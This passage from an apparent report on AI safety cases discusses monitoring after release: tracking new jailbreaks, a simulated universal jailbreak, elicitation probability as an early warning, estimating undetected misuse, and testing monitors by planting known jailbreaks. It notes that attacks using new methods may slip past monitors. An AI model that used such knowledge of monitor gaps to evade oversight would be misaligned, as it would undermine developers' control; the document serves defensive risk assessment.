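Some of the guesses become easier to check once people are using the system. In the safety case, the red team keeps working after release and searches forums and black markets for new jailbreaks. If the estimated risk is on track to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

Whether a one-month response is fast enough depends on how long an attack takes. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to rise above the limit, because attackers still had weeks of work to do. If the model could help someone cause the same harm in a few days, a month would be far too slow. The researchers chose the one-month period arbitrarily, so a real company would have to show that it can respond in the time it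 promises.

Live use can also improve forecasts of rare failures. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability (the chance that a given request produces a harmful answer) among real requests as an early warning. If it climbs from 0.1% to 1%, the company learns that users are finding requests more likely to produce a harmful answer, before many have received one. Real requests also show how attackers have adapted since the test set was written.

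The company's records also contain evidence about the attackers. Blocked requests give a rough count of attempts. The company can see how many people stop after one refusal, how many continue for a week and how many return after a ban, although those who return under another name may look like new users. These figures had the largest effect in the example, and no test before release can supply them.

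A company can count only the misuse it detects. Drug regulators have a similar problem, because doctors and patients don't report many of the side effects that occur after a drug goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance advises against using the rate of reports to say how common a side effect is. Likewise, a company that has confirmed ten cases of misuse could have had 12 cases in total or 1,000.

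Checking random conversations avoids this bias but is very inefficient. If reviewers read 10,000 conversations and find no misuse, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000, so there could still be up to 300,000 cases in a billion conversations. A company could learn more by sending known jailbreaks through its own live system and counting how many the monitors catch. If the monitors catch 80% of these planted attacks and have flagged 40 real ones, the true number is about 50, assuming real attacks are as easy to spot as the planted ones. Attacks that use a new method will probably be harder to spot.

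The estimate of damage per successful attack is the least likely to improve, because serious cases are rare. A company also can't tell from its own records whether an attacker switched to an open-weight model or abandoned the plan.
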